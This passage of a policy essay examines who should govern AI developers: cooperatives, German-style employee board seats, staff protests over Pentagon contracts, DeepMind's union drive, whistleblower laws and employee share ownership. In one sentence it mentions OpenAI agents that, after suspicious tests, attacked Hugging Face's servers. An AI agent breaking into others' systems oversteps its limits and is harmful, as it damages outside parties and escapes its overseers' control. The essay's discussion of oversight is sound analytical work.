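Cooperatives have a decent survival record. Terras and colleagues quote a finding that 80.4% survive their first five years, against 44.1% of companies in general. This comparison is crude, because a group that already has members and a shared need is more likely to last anyway. In a 2014 study of Uruguayan firms, Gabriel Burdín adjusted for other differences and still found that worker-managed firms were roughly 30% less likely to close.

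Worker cooperatives also seem to be at least as productive as similar companies. Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago found in 2012 that conventional firms in several French industries would have produced more with the same staff and equipment if they had organised work as cooperatives did. In Italy, John Pencavel and colleagues found in 2006 that cooperatives paid wages about 14% lower than conventional firms did and changed them more often, but kept employment steadier. An AI company that paid its researchers less than its rivals did might lose them.

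Economists have long worried that cooperatives invest too little, because members can't sell their shares at a profit. Suppose a project costs each member $100 now and saves them $20 a year for ten years. A member who stays all ten years gains $100, but one who expects to leave in three years would save only $60 and so would vote against it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the theory suggests. Pérotin's 2016 review found that worker cooperatives aren't necessarily less capital-intensive than other firms, but Terras and colleagues cite research in which a lack of finance, outside knowledge and skilled staff held back innovation. These studies cover businesses that could start small, while a leading AI developer needs billions before it can compete.

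### The capital problem

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, as Mowshowitz found in its filing. At $100 a member, a cooperative would need

$141 billion ÷ $100 = 1.41 billion members

That is about one in six people on Earth. With 100 million members, each would have to pay $1,410, and few people would risk that much on shares that can't rise in value.

This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic still had $131 billion of cash. Its customers had paid for much of its growth, and a cooperative's customers could do the same. Raising the remaining $10 billion would take 100 million members paying $100 each. But Anthropic's cash also reassures the suppliers with whom it has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, and a cooperative without cash reserves couldn't sign contracts on that scale.

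Supporters of cooperatives have four main answers.

A government could buy computers and let cooperatives use them, though the cooperatives would then depend on politicians to renew their access. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer cost around $100 million, which a million members could have paid at $100 each, and some consumer cooperatives have several million members. A cooperative could use a machine of that size to train specialised models but not to compete with the largest developers. Terras and colleagues want research funders to favour cooperatives when publicly funded projects become businesses, which seems sensible when taxpayers have already borne most of the risk.

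A cooperative can download an open-weight model that somebody else has paid to train and adapt it. READ-COOP did this successfully with TrOCR, a published text-recognition model, adding about 180,000 pages of handwriting to the training data. This is by far the cheapest option. But members can't vote on whether the original developer should release a dangerous model, and the developer may stop publishing new models.

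A cooperative could raise money from outside investors without giving them control. READ-COOP admits "investing members", who don't use the service, and limits them to a quarter of all votes. They earn no interest, so the investors are mainly public bodies and sympathetic institutions. To raise $141 billion, a cooperative would have to offer a substantial return. At 10% a year, it would owe investors $14.1 billion annually before members got anything. Amazon and Google have shown that investors will accept having almost no votes if the profits look good enough, but a cooperative that owed this much would be under much the same pressure to release products as Anthropic is.

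Cooperatives can jointly own another cooperative, which EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, calls a "secondary" cooperative. A hundred large cooperatives that contributed $100 million each would raise $10 billion. Farmers' cooperatives and credit unions have built shared banks this way. However, members would have only indirect control over an AI developer. A farmer would elect a board, whose delegate would elect another board, whose managers would run the developer. The owners may also stop funding it. Fagor, a Spanish appliance maker in the Mondragon federation of worker cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013 after the other cooperatives stopped lending it money.

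Together, the first two answers could support many useful services like Transkribus. A cooperative building the most powerful models would need large outside investment, and investors might eventually ask for voting rights.

### Turning a cooperative into a company

Under READ-COOP's statutes, members can dissolve the cooperative or change its legal form with three quarters of the votes cast, though the law may add further conditions. Members with half of all votes must be present, but if too few come, a second meeting can decide regardless of attendance. At the 2025 turnout, about 30% of all votes would be enough. This is much less strict than the rule described by Terras and colleagues, who write that READ-COOP couldn't become a conventional business or accept a buyout unless every co-owner agreed.

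Members could also profit from selling Transkribus. If they dissolve the cooperative, they can give whatever is left to an organisation with similar aims or share it among themselves. If a technology company paid €26 million for Transkribus and the 261 members split the money equally, each would get about €100,000. Most private members paid €250 to join. Many members are public institutions that care about the archive and might well refuse to sell, but the statutes leave the choice to members, and the hundreds of thousands of other users would have no vote.

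Several large British building societies, which were mortgage lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, gave up member ownership and became ordinary banks. Halifax converted in 1997 and gave free shares to more than seven million members. Some people opened accounts at other societies just to collect the next windfall. Northern Rock converted the same year and collapsed a decade later. None of the societies that converted in that period is still an independent bank.

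Nationwide, which stayed a building society, made new members promise any windfall to charity. An AI cooperative's statutes should similarly bar members from ever receiving its reserves, and should do so from the start. Members have little to lose from such a rule while the business is small, but they may be much less willing to adopt it after someone has offered to buy it.

A cooperative that runs out of money can still be sold without its members' approval. In 2020 the board of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian outdoor shop with more than five million members, sold its business to an American investment firm without a members' vote. The cooperative was insolvent, and a court approved the sale over some members' objections.

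### Members and everyone else

A cooperative spreads profits more evenly than an ordinary company, and no member can hold a $20 billion stake. But members can still gain from harming outsiders, because their share of the profit can exceed their share of the harm.

If a user cooperative with 10 million members made the $10 billion release from the earlier example, each member would get $1,000 and bear $152 of the harm, so a perfectly selfish member would vote for it. Such members would vote against it only if the cooperative had more than 66 million members, a fifth of the American population. In a worker cooperative with 5,000 members, each would get $2 million, so by this measure a user cooperative is much safer.

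A cooperative can serve its members at the expense of outsiders, as rural electric cooperatives in the United States have shown. They belong to their customers and serve about 42 million people. They have relied on coal more than the country's power companies do on average, and in 2024 their national association sued to block federal limits on carbon emissions from power plants. The members reasonably wanted cheap, reliable electricity, but people outside the cooperatives bear most of the damage to the climate.

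The stakes are far smaller at READ-COOP, but its members and other users also have different interests. Private documents that users upload may help train models that benefit everyone on the platform. Members get discounts and can question the directors at meetings, while other users' main options are to contact the help desk or leave.

Open membership lets people who fear a product join and vote against it, if joining is cheap. At READ-COOP, though, the board must approve each new member and can expel one whose conduct is incompatible with the cooperative's interests. The expelled member can appeal to the general meeting but loses their rights in the meantime. The board of an AI cooperative could use similar rules to exclude critics just before an important vote.

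A better safeguard would be to reserve votes for people who don't use the product. READ-COOP already lets public authorities that don't use its product join as investing members, who can hold up to a quarter of the votes. If investing members held the full quarter and all voted against a change to the statutes, they could block it as long as at least one other member didn't vote, because such a change needs three quarters of the votes cast. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so they couldn't stop a release unless a third of the other members joined them.

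## Employees' votes and seats on the board

Members of a cooperative own it, but employees can also elect directors of a company they don't own. Several European countries give employees this right, which is known as codetermination. Leading American AI companies don't give employees this right, so their staff have relied on petitions, resignations and threats to leave. In November 2023, a letter from OpenAI's staff helped to reverse a board decision within days.

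### Codetermination in Germany

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executive board's members. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it at larger ones, as Jäger and Schoefer (2026) explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. Shareholders can still outvote employees at the larger companies, because their side can choose the chair, who gets a second vote if there is a tie.

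A German supervisory board can require managers to get its approval for certain kinds of decision, which could include model releases. Suppose a board of twelve votes on whether to release a dangerous model. If all six employee directors vote against it and all six shareholder directors vote for it, the release passes 7 to 6 on the chair's second vote. The employee directors need only one shareholder director to join them to block it, 7 to 5. On a smaller company's board of six, the two employee directors lose 4 to 2 if the other directors all vote for release.

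Well-paid software staff don't always want representation. When three employees of the German software company SAP tried to set up a works council in 2006, 91% of the staff at the first meeting opposed it. A works council is separate from the board and shares decisions with management on matters such as working hours and the monitoring of staff. German law guarantees the right to form one, and SAP had one later that year.

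### What employee directors change

Companies with employee directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so a simple comparison reveals little about the directors' effect. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining avoided this problem by studying a reform that treated similar companies differently. Stock corporations founded after 10 August 1994 no longer had to give employees a third of the board seats unless they had at least 500 employees, while those founded earlier remained subject to the old rule.

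A company founded in June 1994 is probably much like one founded that October. The economists compared wages at corporations founded shortly before and after the cut-off, using German social security records. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change, in case firms of different ages paid differently for other reasons. The effect of employee directors is then

(older corporations − younger corporations) − (older LLCs − younger LLCs)

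If older corporations paid 3% more than younger ones, and the same were true of limited liability companies (LLCs), the estimated effect would be zero.

Employee directors had close to zero effect on wages. The data rule out a rise of more than about 4%, whereas American unions typically raise wages by 10% to 20%. Pay inequality within companies and employees' share of revenue didn't change either. Companies with employee directors had slightly more capital, if anything, and NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* reports that shareholders' profits don't seem to have suffered. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that workers with this much power would start "eating it up" (the firm) and that investors would stop supplying capital.

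The results from other countries are similar. In 1991, Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation and let each firm negotiate the form. Wages rose a little and productivity rose more. Jäger and Schoefer report that a study of large French firms after 2015 also found small effects, although French industrial relations are much more hostile. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) looked at reforms across Europe since the 1960s and found no effect on national economies. However, national comparisons are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

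Part of the reason the effects are small may be that employee directors can nearly always be outvoted and that many European managers already listen to staff. The German study mainly covers small companies where employees had a third of the seats, so it is weak evidence about boards where they have half.

This research gives little reason to think that employee directors would ruin an AI company, but it doesn't show whether they would make one safer, because none of these studies measured harm to outsiders. Employees already held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board when American regulators revealed in 2015 that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Some of its engineers knew about the software, but directors can do little about such a problem if nobody tells them.

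### From Project Maven to the Pentagon contract of 2026

In 2018, Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a military contract without having any seats on its board. About 4,000 of them signed a petition calling on Google to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and to stay out of warfare, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

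Google removed that pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Staff had already begun to object to newer contracts. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts (The Verge, *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*), but Google kept them.

In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, they argued that refusing was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm, because Google couldn't see how the military used its AI on classified networks. The argument is strong because staff who know a model's weaknesses can't warn anyone about a use they never see. Google still signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any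 lawful purpose". The contract says the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that nothing obliges the Pentagon to comply.

Google staff had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut internal mailing lists and a social network that employees had used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the contract. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have looked more costly.

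A protest at OpenAI over its own Pentagon contract achieved more. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, though the boycott may have influenced him as much as the staff protest did.

Even star researchers have limited influence when they threaten to leave. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for help ending Google's links to American immigration enforcement. Dean suggested that Turner email three executives, including Pichai. Turner thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for Google, but he writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that even a chief scientist can't "constantly get what you want by threatening to quit". Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract, as Kanchwala reported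 in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

American Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Alphabet doesn't recognise it for collective bargaining, but the union has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*.

British law gives DeepMind's London staff a better chance, because a union with enough support can force an employer to recognise it. In May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition. They wanted a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). They also wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's staff in general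 had not voted.

Google declined to grant union recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), staff came away thinking managers weren't taking them seriously, and on 12 November their unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. At the start of December, staff were still waiting for a ballot, which would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

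If the unions win recognition, Google will have to negotiate, but perhaps not over weapons. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers argue bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday, not which contracts the company accepts. The unions' own petition, Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, asks for recognition over "Pay, hours & holidays". The right to refuse a project may be the most realistic of the larger demands, since it concerns an employee's own duties. It would also be useful, because if everyone who could do a piece of work refused, Google would have to drop it or hire others.

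### Letters, gag clauses and whistleblowers

Staff can warn outsiders about a dangerous model only if they can bear the consequences. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

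That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such promises, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels failed. The companies didn't adopt all of these requests, but California later made some of them law.

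DeepMind still had a lifelong ban on criticism in 2026. Sofia Liguori, an engineer there, resigned in October over Google's military work and spoke out despite the ban. Breese reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) that Google then told its British staff it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Liguori didn't achieve her main aim of getting the contracts cancelled, but her former colleagues can now speak more freely.

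Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Developers can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk, or about a breach of the law itself. To count as catastrophic under *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law), a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. Legislators removed contractors from the protections late in the process, and Winshell (2025) called the result an "illusion" in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

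The threshold would have been a problem for an OpenAI engineer who noticed the suspicious tests in June 2026. A warning that the agents might break into another company's servers could easily have been right even if the damage was less than $1 billion. Other Californian law protects people who report crimes, but in June the agents hadn't yet attacked Hugging Face.

SB 53 may do more good inside companies. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Such a channel would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they doubted what the chief executive was telling them.

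In August 2026 Congress was still considering a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect employees who warn of any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A later version covers contractors too. Sayidali and colleagues rightly prefer this threshold to California's. But an employer can always give another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

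Resignations sometimes have effects outside the company. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the talks, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

### Staff who own shares

The engineers who test a model are often the first to know that it is dangerous, and a company can't easily replace them. That makes them good candidates to vote on the model's release. But at the leading AI companies, many of these engineers have most of their wealth in company shares. In the earlier example, an Anthropic employee with $1 million of shares gets about $9,000 from the release and bears $152 of the harm.

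Selling some shares does not help much, because an employee who sold 80% of them would still get about $1,800, far more than their part of the harm. The timing of the sale can matter more. Suppose a release raises the share price by 10% at once, and the damage it does lowers the price by 40% two years later. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million before the release gains $100,000 by selling straight after it. If company rules make them wait three years, the employee loses $340,000 and so has a good reason to vote against the release. A waiting period works only for harm that eventually hurts the company.

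Companies usually hand over, or "vest", an employee's shares in stages, often over four years, and a person who leaves gives up the rest. Someone with a $4 million award who resigns in protest after one year loses $3 million. Vesting therefore makes staff think further ahead but also makes dissent expensive. A company could encourage long-term thinking without penalizing dissent by letting shares vest quickly and delaying their sale. An employee who resigned would keep the shares, but nobody could sell just after a risky launch.

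A promise to donate shares does little to reduce an employee's personal gain from a higher share price until they carry it out. An irrevocable gift reduces that gain as much as a sale would. If the gift goes to a fund whose grants they direct, they may still want the price to rise so that the charities receive more. Letting someone else choose the charities would weaken that motive.

There is little direct evidence on how much owning shares influences AI staff. The 2023 letter at OpenAI doesn't settle the question, because staff also had other reasons to sign. Kokotajlo risked a large sum to speak, which shows that some employees will do so, but those who kept quiet are harder to notice. A company could learn more by surveying staff anonymously on whether they would release a particular model, and comparing the answers of people with large and small holdings.

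### One vote each or one vote a share

Companies could give employees one vote each as workers, or votes in proportion to their shares as shareholders. Suppose an AI company as valuable as Anthropic has 100 early employees with $50 million of shares each and 900 later ones with $1 million each.

| | 100 early employees | 900 later employees |
|---|---|---|
| Gain each from the $10 billion release | About $450,000 | About $9,000 |
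| Votes with one each | 10% | 90% |
| Votes by shareholding | 85% | 15% |

Suppose a company's later employees outnumber its early ones, but the early ones hold far more shares. If the later employees all oppose a release and the early ones all support it, the later employees win if each person has one vote but lose badly if votes are allocated by shareholding. Voting by shareholding gives the most power to the people with the most to gain. It also gives votes to former staff who kept their shares, but none to a safety tester who joined last month and has not yet received any.

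Giving each employee one vote is clearly better for the public, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since even the later employees gain more than they lose. Most people would probably give up $9,000 if they were sure it would prevent $50 billion of harm. But they will rarely be sure, and it is easier to believe that a test result is reassuring when a launch will pay for a house. Even employees without shares depend on the company for their wages.

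Employees with the strongest objections also tend to leave. If only current staff could vote, Kokotajlo, Turner and Liguori would all have lost their votes just when they had most to say. Letting former employees vote for two years after leaving would partly fix this.

A vote of the whole staff would also dilute the influence of experts. If 200 of a company's 5,000 employees test models for dangers, they have 4% of the votes, and salespeople may outnumber them. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a vote on a few matters, but letting the safety staff elect a board director would make better use of their knowledge. That director would see the test results, and a secret ballot would prevent managers from finding out how their staff voted.

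The company could pay this director in cash and require them to hold no shares. German practice offers a partial model. On a supervisory board of twelve, two of the six employee seats go to union nominees, who often work outside the company. German unions also expect their board members to give most of their directors' fees to a foundation.
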